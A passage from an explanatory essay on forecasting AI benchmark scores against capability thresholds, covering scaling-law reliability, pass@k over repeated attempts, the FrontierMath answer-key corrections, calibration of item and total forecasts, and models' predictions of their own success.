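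This is good evidence because OpenAI registered the predictions in advance. But it predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which doesn't determine the expected total. Two problems with pass rates of 90 and 10 percent have the same average logarithm as two at 30 percent each, but the first pair has an expected total of 1 and the second 0.6. Grouping the problems by difficulty makes such differences smaller, since pass rates within a group are more alike. A forecast for the whole benchmark would also have to cover the 15 hardest problems, which could decide whether a model reaches a high threshold.

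*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a method for measuring pass rates on hard items. A model keeps attempting an item until it has succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. Its score is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. A model that stops after one success, on attempt 2,000, scores 0.05 percent, but it would almost certainly fail the item on an ordinary test.

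Stopping at the first success inflates the average score, because some successes come early by luck. On an item with a true pass rate of 10 percent, the score would average about 26 percent. A forecaster who added up such scores would overestimate the total. Using a fixed number of attempts avoids this bias, but detecting very low pass rates then takes many attempts.

Hu, Liu and colleagues trained two series of models and used those with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how a model with 2.4 billion would perform. They compared fitting a single curve to the average score on the whole test with fitting a curve to each item and averaging the predictions. The table gives the pass rates in percent.

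| Test | Measured | One curve for the total | Average of item curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99 | 6.55 | 5.99 |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28 | 5.19 | 4.40 |
| Date Understanding | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.352 |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261 | 0.238 | 0.311 |

The item curves were closer in three of the four tests. They do better when difficulty varies widely, because easy items can be near 100 percent while hard ones have barely started to improve, and no single curve describes both well. On Emoji Movie, where models guess a film from emoji, the item curves did worse and overshot by 19 percent.

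Four results from two small models aren't enough to show which approach is better. Hu, Liu and colleagues also gave the item forecasts extra information, using the loss on the correct answer for items too hard to give usable pass rates. Some abilities improved faster than either kind of curve allows. On five of eight tasks that test whether a model can pick up unusual patterns from examples, progress accelerated with model size, so a curve fitted to small models would forecast scores that are too low for large ones.

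### How often the trends hold

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18, or 39 percent, closely followed the expected relationship between loss and performance. On the other 28, results got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

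Small changes in method could change the results. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, which used a different number of answer choices. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, one training dataset looked better than another when Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on code.

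The 39 percent is the share of tasks that closely fit one family of curves, not the share that could be forecast usefully. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular, even though a forecaster with data from the middle of the rise might extend it well. They also note that better methods could overcome the difficulties. Still, their result means that a forecaster should check for a trend on the benchmark in question before extending one.

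Researchers at Apple answered part of the criticism by dropping the loss from the forecast. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict the score directly from compute:

−log(score) = A ÷ computeᵅ

For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first adjusted the score for guessing. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted the results of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much compute as any run in the fit. Over twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while the two versions of the two-step approach had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7.

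Krajewski and colleagues blame compounding, in which the second step amplifies errors from the first, but that can't be the whole explanation. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that gave the usual S-shaped formula the true loss, so that its first step was perfect. The formula still missed by 3.56 points on average over 66 tasks. The paper's own method, a small neural network called NeuNeu, missed by 1.99 points.

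NeuNeu takes as input a model's scores from the first fifth of its training and the probabilities it gives to about 256,000 separate tokens. A version given only the past scores predicted better than the S-shaped formula on nine of the ten main benchmarks. Adding the separate token probabilities improved the predictions on all ten, while a version with only their average did worse than past scores alone on most of them. Past totals were therefore already a strong guide, and the detail that averaging removes improved the predictions further.

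These studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe, fitted only scores at least 5 points above chance, and predicted less than one order of magnitude ahead. They accept that results depend on the training data and that trends can be unreliable below a certain scale. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models across different datasets and setups, where far more can go wrong. A developer forecasting its own next model may have conditions like those in the Krajewski study, but an outsider forecasting a competitor's model usually has to deal with the differences that Lourie, Hu and Cho examined.

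### Extrapolating totals or adding up items

Extrapolating the total directly is the better starting point when a benchmark has a long record and models score well above chance on it. This method needs no item data, and summing the items cancels many of their separate errors before anyone fits a curve. Its past forecast errors also include any errors the items shared, so they give a realistic idea of how far the next forecast could miss.

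Suppose a model is forecast to score 55 percent and the threshold is 60 percent. If the errors are normally distributed, an average error of 6 points, as in Owen's back-tests, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. The model then has about a 25 percent chance of reaching the threshold.

Most scaling studies don't provide this range. Krajewski and colleagues list calibrated ranges as future work. NeuNeu produces them, and its 80 percent ranges contained 77.6 percent of the results. This is encouraging, but the figure pools many tasks and stages of training, and the forecasts are for models much smaller than those that threshold rules cover.

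Forecasts built from items work better when the total is a poor guide, for example because scores are still near zero or a new edition has a different mix of difficulty. Xu and colleagues at ByteDance compromise by forecasting from groups of similar items, which keep much of the information about difficulty and are less noisy than single items. They had each of their smaller models answer every item 100 times, grouped items whose pass rates rose similarly, and fitted a curve to each group. They dropped groups with no usable trend, then used the relationship between the remaining items and the full benchmark to predict the total. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the average error on eight benchmarks was 1.55 percent.

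None of these studies compares the most-likely count with the sum of the probabilities on the same items, and we know of no other published comparison on AI benchmarks. The PassUntil experiment is the closest. It compares item forecasts with a forecast of the total, but both use probabilities, which Hu, Liu and colleagues never round to yes or no. Arithmetic therefore proves that rounding distorts the count, but the size of the distortion on real AI forecasts remains unmeasured.

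Hu, Liu and colleagues could compare the most-likely count with the expected total using the item predictions they already have. On the first HumanEval test, those predictions average 5.99 percent, so fewer than 12 percent of the problems can have a predicted pass rate above one half. Depending on how the probabilities are spread across the problems, the most-likely count could be anywhere from zero to almost twice the expected total.

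## Treating unsolved items as out of reach

Many forecasters have no probabilities for individual items, only a record of which items earlier models solved. Treating an item as within reach if any model has solved it even once, and as out of reach if none has, again reduces probabilities to yes or no. The resulting forecast can be too high or too low.

The usual measure of success over repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p and the attempts are independent, then

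pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

because (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all k attempts fail. A model with a 5 percent chance on an item has a 40 percent chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and an 81 percent chance in 32. The pass@k of a benchmark is the average of this number over its items, and pass@1 is the ordinary expected pass rate.

If a model has a 2 percent chance of solving an item on each attempt, it has about even odds of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. Counting every item the model has ever solved therefore works like using a cut-off of 2 percent instead of 50 percent. This overstates what the model will solve in a single run, just as low cut-offs inflated the ecologists' species counts.

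An evaluator who has recorded 32 attempts can estimate pass@16 by calculating the share of all possible groups of 16 attempts that contain a success. If the model solved an item once, half of the groups include that success, so the estimate is 50 percent. Using 1/32 as p in the formula gives only 40 percent, because the formula tends to underestimate when p is estimated from a few attempts.

### Small chances that look like zero

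A model that has failed an item 32 times may still have some chance of solving it. If that chance were 9 percent on each attempt, the model would fail 32 times in a row about 5 percent of the time, so 9 percent is the usual 95 percent upper limit. For a larger number of failed attempts, k, the limit is close to 3 ÷ k.

This limit applies to a single item and is far too high for a large group of unsolved items. If 100 items each had a 9 percent chance per attempt, the model would have solved about 95 of them at least once in 32 attempts. When a large group is still unsolved, most of its items must have much smaller chances, and a forecaster who treats those chances as zero makes only a small error as long as the model stays the same.

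Treating an unsolved item as out of reach can make the forecast for the next model too low. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), a study by Greg Burnham, gives the example of a problem with ten steps. A model that gets each step right half the time has about a 0.1 percent chance of solving the problem and needs 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. After 32 attempts, it would almost certainly have failed every time. But if its successor gets each step right 90 percent of the time, that model has a 35 percent chance of solving the problem on a single attempt.

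A forecaster can adjust estimates for a stronger AI model by multiplying the odds on every item by the same factor, as the Rasch model does. This would raise an estimate of 0.1 percent for the item but leave an estimate of zero at zero.

### Why extra attempts help slowly

Suppose a benchmark has five groups of 20 items. A model's chance of solving an item in one attempt is 50 percent in the first group and ten times smaller in each group after that, down to 0.005 percent in the last. The table shows the model's pass@k, in percent, on this benchmark and two others. One has 100 equally hard items and the same pass@1. The other is the unequal benchmark with wrong answer keys for the 40 hardest items, so the grader rejects every right answer to them.

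| Attempts | Equal items | Unequal items | Unequal items, 40 with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 69 | 29 | 29 |
| 100 | 100 | 49 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 69 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 88 | 60 |

A hundred attempts solve practically all the items when they are equally hard. When difficulty varies, the easy items are soon solved but few of the hard ones are, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds only about 20 points. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found similarly slow and steady growth in *Large Language Monkeys*, for several models and kinds of task. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute this pattern to the spread of difficulty. The chance of failing any one item shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but the overall score on a benchmark with enough very hard items improves much more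 slowly.

After 100 attempts, the last two columns differ by one point, so a forecaster looking at either curve at that point could not tell whether the remaining items were very hard or impossible to get marked right.

### The FrontierMath ceiling

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A model taking the test can run Python code while it works and submits its answer as a short program. The original version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, 290 of them private, and 50 exceptionally hard ones in Tier 4.

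In October 2025 Burnham asked how many of the 290 private problems the models of the time could solve in at least one attempt. FrontierMath suits this question because its answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, which a model is very unlikely to guess. The table gives the percentage of problems that OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent solved at least once.

| Runs | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
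|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 27 |
| 2 | 35 | 34 |
| 4 | 39 | 40 |
| 8 | 43 | 45 |
| 16 | 45 | 49 |
| 32 | 46 | |

Each doubling of the number of runs added about one percentage point less than the previous doubling. Burnham extended that pattern and guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50 percent. As a check, Burnham had GPT-5 make another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

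The unsolved problems hardly mattered for GPT-5 itself. Doubling the number of runs from 16 to 32 added about four solved problems, so a 33rd run could be expected to add at most a quarter of one.

Burnham then pooled 127 runs from many models, which together had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57 percent. The models solved largely the same problems, and the 32 GPT-5 runs added only one that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent added 14 such problems, probably because it was the only model in the pool that could search the web.

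To estimate the ceiling, Burnham added 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and 6 for further runs of all the other models, assuming that none of these gains would overlap. That gave 70 percent. If another 10 percent of the problems were faulty, about 20 percent were out of reach for the models of October 2025.

Burnham described part of the estimate as guesswork and noted that the data could not distinguish a zero chance of solving a problem from a very small one, or rule out slow growth without a limit. Because of a software bug, GPT-5 had also run at medium reasoning effort instead of high, as intended, so its true limit might have been a few points higher. The ceiling applied only to existing models. Epoch AI had projected that scores would reach 70 percent in the first half of 2026, which Burnham found "believable", since a new model could get most of the way by reliably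 solving the problems that older ones had solved once.

### The faulty answer keys

For several months, scores stayed under the ceiling of 57 percent, the share of problems that earlier models had solved between them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 50 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 52.4 percent for GPT-5.5 Pro.

On May 11 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a new version on June 12 that addressed errors in 42 percent of the original benchmark. In Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5, leaving 295. When Burnham wrote in October, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 percent of the problems, so allowing for errors in 10 percent seemed cautious.

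If an item's answer key is wrong, every model has practically no chance of getting credit on any attempt. More attempts don't help, because the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − 0)ᵏ, which is zero however large k is. Running more models doesn't help either, because they all fail the item, just as they would if it were extremely hard. Many of the ten problems that GPT-5 attempted another 100 times probably had faulty keys, and if so, even a million attempts would not have earned credit on those problems.

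The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two cases from January 2026. GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had answered one Tier 4 problem correctly but got no credit because of a fault in the grader. A public problem had an error in its wording, and several models had given the right answer to the question as written. An evaluator could have noticed such cases by reading the answers, particularly where models gave the same "wrong" number. Agreement alone would not have proved the answer key wrong, since models often make the same mistakes.

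Comparing models did not reveal the errors, because they lowered every model's score. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores are higher across the board on the corrected version, but the rankings are similar. The errors can still change whether a model crosses a fixed threshold. GPT-5 scored 29 percent on the original problems, well short of a threshold of 50 percent. It scored 55 percent on the corrected ones, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, which would have put it over that threshold.

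### Corrections and ability

GPT-5's two scores are the best available measure of the corrections' effect, because both come from the same model. GPT-5 scored 55 percent on one run of the corrected problems, which is higher than the limit Burnham had estimated for any number of runs on the original ones. A different reasoning setting may explain a little of the 26-point rise, but high effort had scored only 2 points more than medium on the original version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved, from 10 percent to 25, although connection failures had somewhat lowered its earlier score.

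Removing five problems can account for less than one percentage point of GPT-5's rise. The model went from solving about 85 problems to solving about 157 of the 285 remaining private ones. If its results on the unchanged problems stayed roughly the same, the 72 extra successes came from the 123 corrected problems, so it solved at least 59 percent of those. It had solved at most 52 percent of the unchanged problems. The problems with faulty keys had looked too hard for GPT-5, but after Epoch AI corrected them, they were no harder for it than the others.

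In June 2026, ten months after GPT-5's release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on the corrected version. That is 58 points above GPT-5's original 29 percent, but about 26 of those points come from the corrections and 32 from the difference between the two models.

This split depends on which version of the problems is used to measure ability. Scores on the original problems rose by 23 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, but faulty answer keys limited how much a stronger model could gain. On the corrected problems, ability had already improved a good deal by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 Pro* gives 56 percent for that model, released in October, and its *GPT-5.2* gives 67 percent for a model released in December.

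OpenAI's access to the benchmark may also have raised scores. OpenAI has all 290 original private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the rest. But the difference was not statistically significant, and on Tier 4 the model did better on the problems that Epoch AI had held back, solving 55 percent of them and 25 percent of the others.

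Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that models had reached 94 percent by September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record that month on Epoch's index of mathematical ability. The corrections came three months earlier, so they don't explain this last rise.

Epoch AI's projection of 70 percent in the first half of 2026 came true on the corrected problems but may have been impossible on the original ones. At most 172 of the 300 original problems in Tiers 1–3 were sound, so if no model ever got credit on a faulty problem, the highest possible score was about 57 percent. That would also mean that models had already solved nearly every sound problem at least once by October 2025. Models probably did get credit on some faulty problems, since a problem can be ambiguously worded and still have the answer its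 author intended. Even so, the ceiling that Burnham attributed mostly to the models could have come mostly from flaws in the test.

### How much past failures tell a forecaster

A record of failure still helps predict whether a new model will solve a problem, as a small test on Tier 4 shows. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, models had solved 13 of its 48 private problems before GPT-5.2 Pro attempted them all. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 (85 percent) and 4 of the other 35 (11 percent).

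Yet a forecaster who treated the 35 unsolved problems as out of reach would have ruled out a score of 14, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 15. Epoch AI found faults in two problems during the evaluation, and corrections may explain part of the surprise, but not all of it, because at least two of the four new solutions must have been to other problems.

A single attempt at a problem is a rough guide even to what the same model can solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in the ChatGPT app and six in Epoch AI's own test setup, for a total of eight different problems. Each run therefore missed two problems that the model solved in the other, and a forecaster who relied on one run would have treated those two as out of reach.

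A model can also solve a new problem without being better at mathematics. On one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. A forecaster who judged only the difficulty of the mathematics would have missed that possibility.

By June, Claude Fable 5 had solved 88 percent of the corrected Tier 4, and the best score has since reached 100 percent. Models have now solved every private problem that Epoch AI kept, including any that all models had failed a year earlier.

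FrontierMath is therefore strong evidence against giving unsolved items a probability of zero. But Burnham made no forecasts for individual items, so FrontierMath doesn't test whether adding up probabilities works better than counting likely successes. It also doesn't show that other benchmarks have as many errors.

A threshold forecast can include the risk of faulty answer keys as a separate uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is 60 percent and a forecaster expects the next model to solve 85 percent of the sound problems. The share of faulty problems is equally likely to be 10 or 42 percent. The model would score about 77 percent in the first case and 49 percent in the second, so the probability of crossing the threshold is about one half. Running older models another thousand times would not show which share is correct. Having experts check 30 randomly chosen problems usually would, since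 they would find about 3 faulty ones on average in the first case and 13 in the second.

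## Calibration of items and calibration of totals

A forecaster who keeps the item probabilities unrounded, and gives unsolved items some chance, still needs to check whether the probabilities are good. The usual check is calibration, which means that models should solve about 20 percent of the items forecast at 20 percent. This is the right check for the expected total. Suppose a forecaster makes 1,000 forecasts, covering ten models and 100 items, with 600 of the forecasts at 20 percent and 400 at 70 percent. If they are calibrated, the models succeed 120 times in the first group and 280 times in the second. The total of 400 successes, an average of 40 per model, equals the sum of the probabilities.

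The guarantee holds only for the population on which the forecasts are calibrated. The 600 forecasts at 20 percent might consist of 300 for mathematics items, where models succeed 30 percent of the time, and 300 for law items, where they succeed 10 percent of the time. The two errors cancel when the items are pooled, but the forecast total for a mathematics-only benchmark would be too low.

Calibration also doesn't require any skill at telling items apart. A forecaster who gave 40 percent to all 1,000 items would be calibrated too, and would get the same average total.

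### Right about the items, wrong about every total

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 items a 50 percent chance of being solved. Half of future models are strong and solve 80 items, and the other half are weak and solve 20. If no item is easier than another, models solve each item half of the time, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated over all models. The expected total of 50 also matches the average total.

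A forecaster who treats the items as independent gets a standard deviation of 5 and a 95 percent range of 40 to 60, which never contains the result. The forecaster gives a model a 3 percent chance of crossing a threshold of 60, but half of all models cross it. The actual standard deviation is 30, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between items.

Adding items to the benchmark would not reveal the problem, because all the results from one model give only one observation of the shared error. With 10,000 items, a strong model would solve 8,000, and the forecaster would learn precisely that this one model was better than expected. Pooling results across models can even hide the error. After one strong and one weak model, the forecaster would have 20,000 results, exactly half of them successes, and a calibration chart that looks perfect, although both totals were 30 percentage points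 away from the forecast.

Testing more models makes the average pass rate more precise. Its standard error over n models is 30 ÷ √n percentage points, however many items each model attempts. With 36 models the standard error is 5 points, so 3,600 results on the 100-item benchmark estimate the average no more precisely than 100 independent results would. Even this precision assumes that the models' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful for models from one developer or models released soon after the same advance in training.

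### Tests for a forecast total

The most direct test is coverage. The forecaster gives a 90 percent range for each model's total, and over many models about 90 percent of the totals should fall inside their ranges. Evidence accumulates slowly because each model provides only one total. Even if the ranges are exactly right, three or more of ten independent totals will fall outside them about 7 percent of the time.

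A range of 0 to 100 always contains the result, so coverage alone is too easy to achieve. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026), a paper on fitting equations to data, therefore also measures how narrow the ranges are and uses a score that combines the two. The standard version of this interval score for a 95 percent range is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the result falls outside the range, and lower is better. In the example above, the range of 40 to 60 scores 20 + 40 × 20 = 820 for every model. A range of 20 to 80 scores 60, and a range of 0 to 100 scores 100.

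Another test is to check where each actual result falls in its forecast distribution. If the forecaster has simulated the total 10,000 times, they can calculate the share of runs below the actual result, placing ties at random. Over many models, these shares should be spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. If they pile up at both ends, as they would in the example, the forecasts are too narrow. If they gather in the middle, the forecasts are too wide, and if most are near the top, the forecasts are too low.

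For a threshold rule, the forecaster can score the crossing probability itself. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the model crosses and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecast assigned to what happened. Lower scores are better for both. The table compares two forecasts for the threshold of 60 in the example.

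| Forecast of crossing | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent, assuming independence | 0.47 | 1.77 |
| 50 percent, allowing for strong and weak models | 0.25 | 0.69 |

These two forecasters get the same Brier score on every item. Both give each item a 50 percent chance of being solved, so both score 0.25 whether the model solves it or not. A good item score is therefore no evidence that a forecaster has the crossing probability right.

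Tests on real data also have to keep the items used to make a prediction separate from the items used to check it. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) points out that when earlier work predicted a benchmark score from some of its items, the score included those same items, so any method would look perfect once it had all of them. The paper's own tests use items withheld from the predictor.

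### Counting with a fitted cut-off

Some of the best evidence on adding up probabilities comes from older work on image and text classifiers, which sort inputs into classes and give each class a probability. The highest probability is the classifier's confidence in its answer. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) wanted to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data without knowing the right answers. The obvious estimate is the average confidence, which is the sum of the confidences divided by the number of items.

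Their alternative, Average Thresholded Confidence, counts the items on which the classifier's confidence is above a cut-off. The cut-off is chosen on a set of items with known answers, so that the share of items above it equals the classifier's accuracy on that set. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 such pictures, and exactly 80 of its answers have a confidence above 0.93. The cut-off is then 0.93, and if 650 of 1,000 new pictures are above it, the estimated accuracy is 65 percent.

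The table gives the average error of both estimates, in percentage points, after Garg and colleagues calibrated the confidences on the original data.

| New data | Average confidence | Fitted cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures from other sources | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Pictures of digits from other collections | 14.8 | 2.4 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Animals, same subtypes as in training | 10.5 | 4.0 |
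| Animals, subtypes missing from training | 26.1 | 14.5 |

A count can thus be more accurate than a sum when the probabilities are poor. The problem with counting most likely outcomes is that the cut-off is fixed at one half. With only two classes, the higher probability is never below one half, so this cut-off would estimate 100 percent accuracy for every two-class classifier. Garg and colleagues estimated accuracy well because they fitted the cut-off to a known result.

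A fitted cut-off works only if the probabilities vary enough for some cut-off to give the right count. On the invented benchmark with 70 items at 30 percent and 30 at 90 percent, the expected total is 48, but any cut-off gives 0, 30 or 100. Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of change in the data, because the same new inputs can be consistent with two different accuracies, depending on how the link between inputs and right answers has changed.

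The method is also harder to apply to a threshold forecast because Garg and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and changed the data, whereas the forecaster keeps the items and changes the model. If the previous model did better than its item forecasts, the fitted cut-off will be low and will give too high a count for a new model that does worse than forecast. The experiments tested average accuracy, and the method produces a single number with no range.

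### Predicting success item by item

An assessor is a program trained to predict, before a particular AI model attempts an item, whether the model will solve it. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) built simple assessors for 41 language models that took numerical summaries of each question's text as input. They trained the assessors on part of the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro and tested them on the rest.

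Most of the 492 combinations of model and assessor ranked solved items above failed ones close to 50 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing, and the best did so about 70 percent of the time. On a measure based on the Brier score, most were little better or worse than giving every item the model's average pass rate. When Pacchiardi and colleagues tested the assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that was not in the assessors' training data, predictions were worse still, and different combinations did best.

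These results are poor for individual items, but they are little evidence of how well the total can be predicted. A forecast that gives every item the model's average pass rate can't distinguish the items the model is likely to pass from those it is likely to fail, yet it predicts the total well as long as the mix of items stays the same.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) did better by describing what each question demands. It uses ADeLe, a set of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which GPT-4o rates from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. A separate assessor for each of 15 models is trained on these ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The table gives averages over the models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

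| Test questions | Solved item ranked above failed item | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 84 percent | 1 point |
| New tasks | 81 percent | 2 points |
| New benchmarks | 75 percent | 4 points |

The calibration error is the average gap between forecast and observed success in groups of items with similar forecasts. It can't be smaller than the gap between the average forecast and the pass rate, so on new tasks the expected total for a typical model should differ from the actual total by no more than about 2 items per hundred. But this figure pools all the test questions, so forecasts could be too high on one benchmark and too low on another, and the errors could cancel.

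Questions from twenty benchmarks of very different difficulty are probably easier to rank than questions from one exam, so ADeLe's higher ranking figures don't prove that its assessors are better than PredictaBoard's.

On new benchmarks, the ranking figure fell by 5 to 11 points for reasoning models and by 1 to 6 for the others. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026), which uses an item response model, likewise found prediction much harder on a new kind of test than on new questions of a familiar kind. ADeLe had few extremely hard questions, and the best models still had a success rate well above zero even at the top of its scales, so the forecasts could not be tested on items near the limit of what those models could do.

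The larger gap for a threshold forecast is that each of these assessors is trained on results from the model it predicts. Its training data already show how strong that model is, so the test leaves out uncertainty about a future model's strength, which is the main source of shared error.

Tests of programming agents give some idea of how large this error is. Ge and colleagues estimated the ability of 30 combinations of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified from the separate abilities of the two parts, before the combinations had attempted any tasks. The average error was 0.79 units of ability. If the forecast for an item is 50 percent, an error that large means the true chance is 69 or 31 percent, and the forecasts for all other items are off in the same direction. Testing a combination on about 10 randomly chosen tasks gave equally accurate estimates. The error should be larger for an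 entirely new model, because these combinations were made of known parts.

When no agent has tried a benchmark, the difficulty of its tasks must be predicted, which adds error. Ge and colleagues' best method ranked a solved task above a failed one 70 percent of the time on SWE-bench Pro and 74 percent on GSO, a test of making programs faster. With difficulties estimated from actual results, the figure was 91 percent on both.

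### Models' predictions of their own success

A language model can also forecast its own results. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families for their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. They compared the average stated probability with the share of tasks solved, which tests the expected total.

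Every model overestimated the total number of tasks it would solve. Most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. The exception was Anthropic's Claude models, which became steadily less overconfident as general capability rose and also seemed to get better at telling the tasks apart. Reasoning was switched off, because a reasoning model could have solved the task before stating its chances.

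An overestimate on every task is a shared error, and showing the model its record may not remove it. Barkan and colleagues gave models sequences of nine tasks, chosen so that each model could solve about half. Predictions stayed above 50 percent for every model, even after it had been shown its failures. On longer programming tasks, Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Lowering the odds on all tasks by a fixed factor, fitted to earlier results, seems a better remedy than asking the model to correct itself, though the factor may not suit the next model.

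Asking models to rate their effort instead of their confidence may help. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate their confidence, ability and effort from 1 to 10. In most cases, low effort ratings predicted success better than high confidence ratings did, and the effort ratings were less optimistic. Larger models' confidence was better calibrated on standard tasks, but on hard tasks even the largest models remained much too confident, which is consistent with the summary in the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026).

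That pattern is bad for threshold forecasts because hard items tend to decide whether a model crosses a high threshold. The ratings are also not probabilities, so a forecaster would have to convert them before adding them up. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested item forecasts and average optimism, while Barkan and colleagues tested item forecasts and the average pass rate. Neither group tested a range for the total.

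### Ranges for whole scores

Researchers can also forecast a whole score directly, without forecasting each item, and test the forecast against one result per model and benchmark. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 a description of a benchmark and asked what GPT-4 or GPT-4o had scored on it. On records from 2025, the average error was 14.8 points, compared with 23 for always guessing the average score. This test, too, covers only single guesses without ranges.

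Statistical models fitted to many published scores have produced more reliable ranges. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that nearly all of its 95 percent ranges for scores on two public leaderboards contained the actual score. For each test, the fit excluded models related to the one being predicted, which makes the result more convincing. Most ranges were narrow, but those for the science benchmark GPQA and the reasoning benchmark MuSR were wider.

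*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) sets the width of its 80 percent ranges from prediction errors on other benchmarks, so it doesn't have to assume a bell curve. The ranges narrowed as the method was given more models' scores on the benchmark being predicted. A forecaster could also set ranges from past errors, but should use errors from forecasts of models that didn't exist yet, because filling in a missing score for an existing model is easier than predicting a future model's score.

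The ranges that language models give for their own predictions have been too narrow. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had a single language model play all five experts on a panel. The panel predicted each AI agent's success rate on three cybersecurity benchmarks after seeing the other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 points, compared with 12 to 20 points from guessing the average of the other agents. The predictions were also well calibrated on average, but the experts' ranges contained the true rate in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

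Lorenz and Fritz caution that these were plausible ranges rather than formal 90 or 95 percent ranges. *QuantSightBench* (2026) asked language models for 90 percent ranges on general questions with numerical answers, and none reached 90 percent coverage. Newer models came closer than their predecessors.

A forecast range that is too narrow can badly distort the probability of crossing a threshold. Suppose a forecaster expects a score of 50, with a standard deviation of 5, and the threshold is 60. If the errors follow a bell curve, the crossing probability is about 2 percent. But if only 60 percent of past results fell inside the forecaster's 90 percent ranges, the true standard deviation is nearly twice as large, and the crossing probability is about 15 percent.

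Even this correction assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones. On CyberGym, one of Lorenz and Fritz's benchmarks, the predictions were furthest off for the highest scores, where the agent outperformed every agent the panel had seen. A developer's next model is often in that position when it first approaches a threshold.

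## How forecasts of benchmark scores have fared

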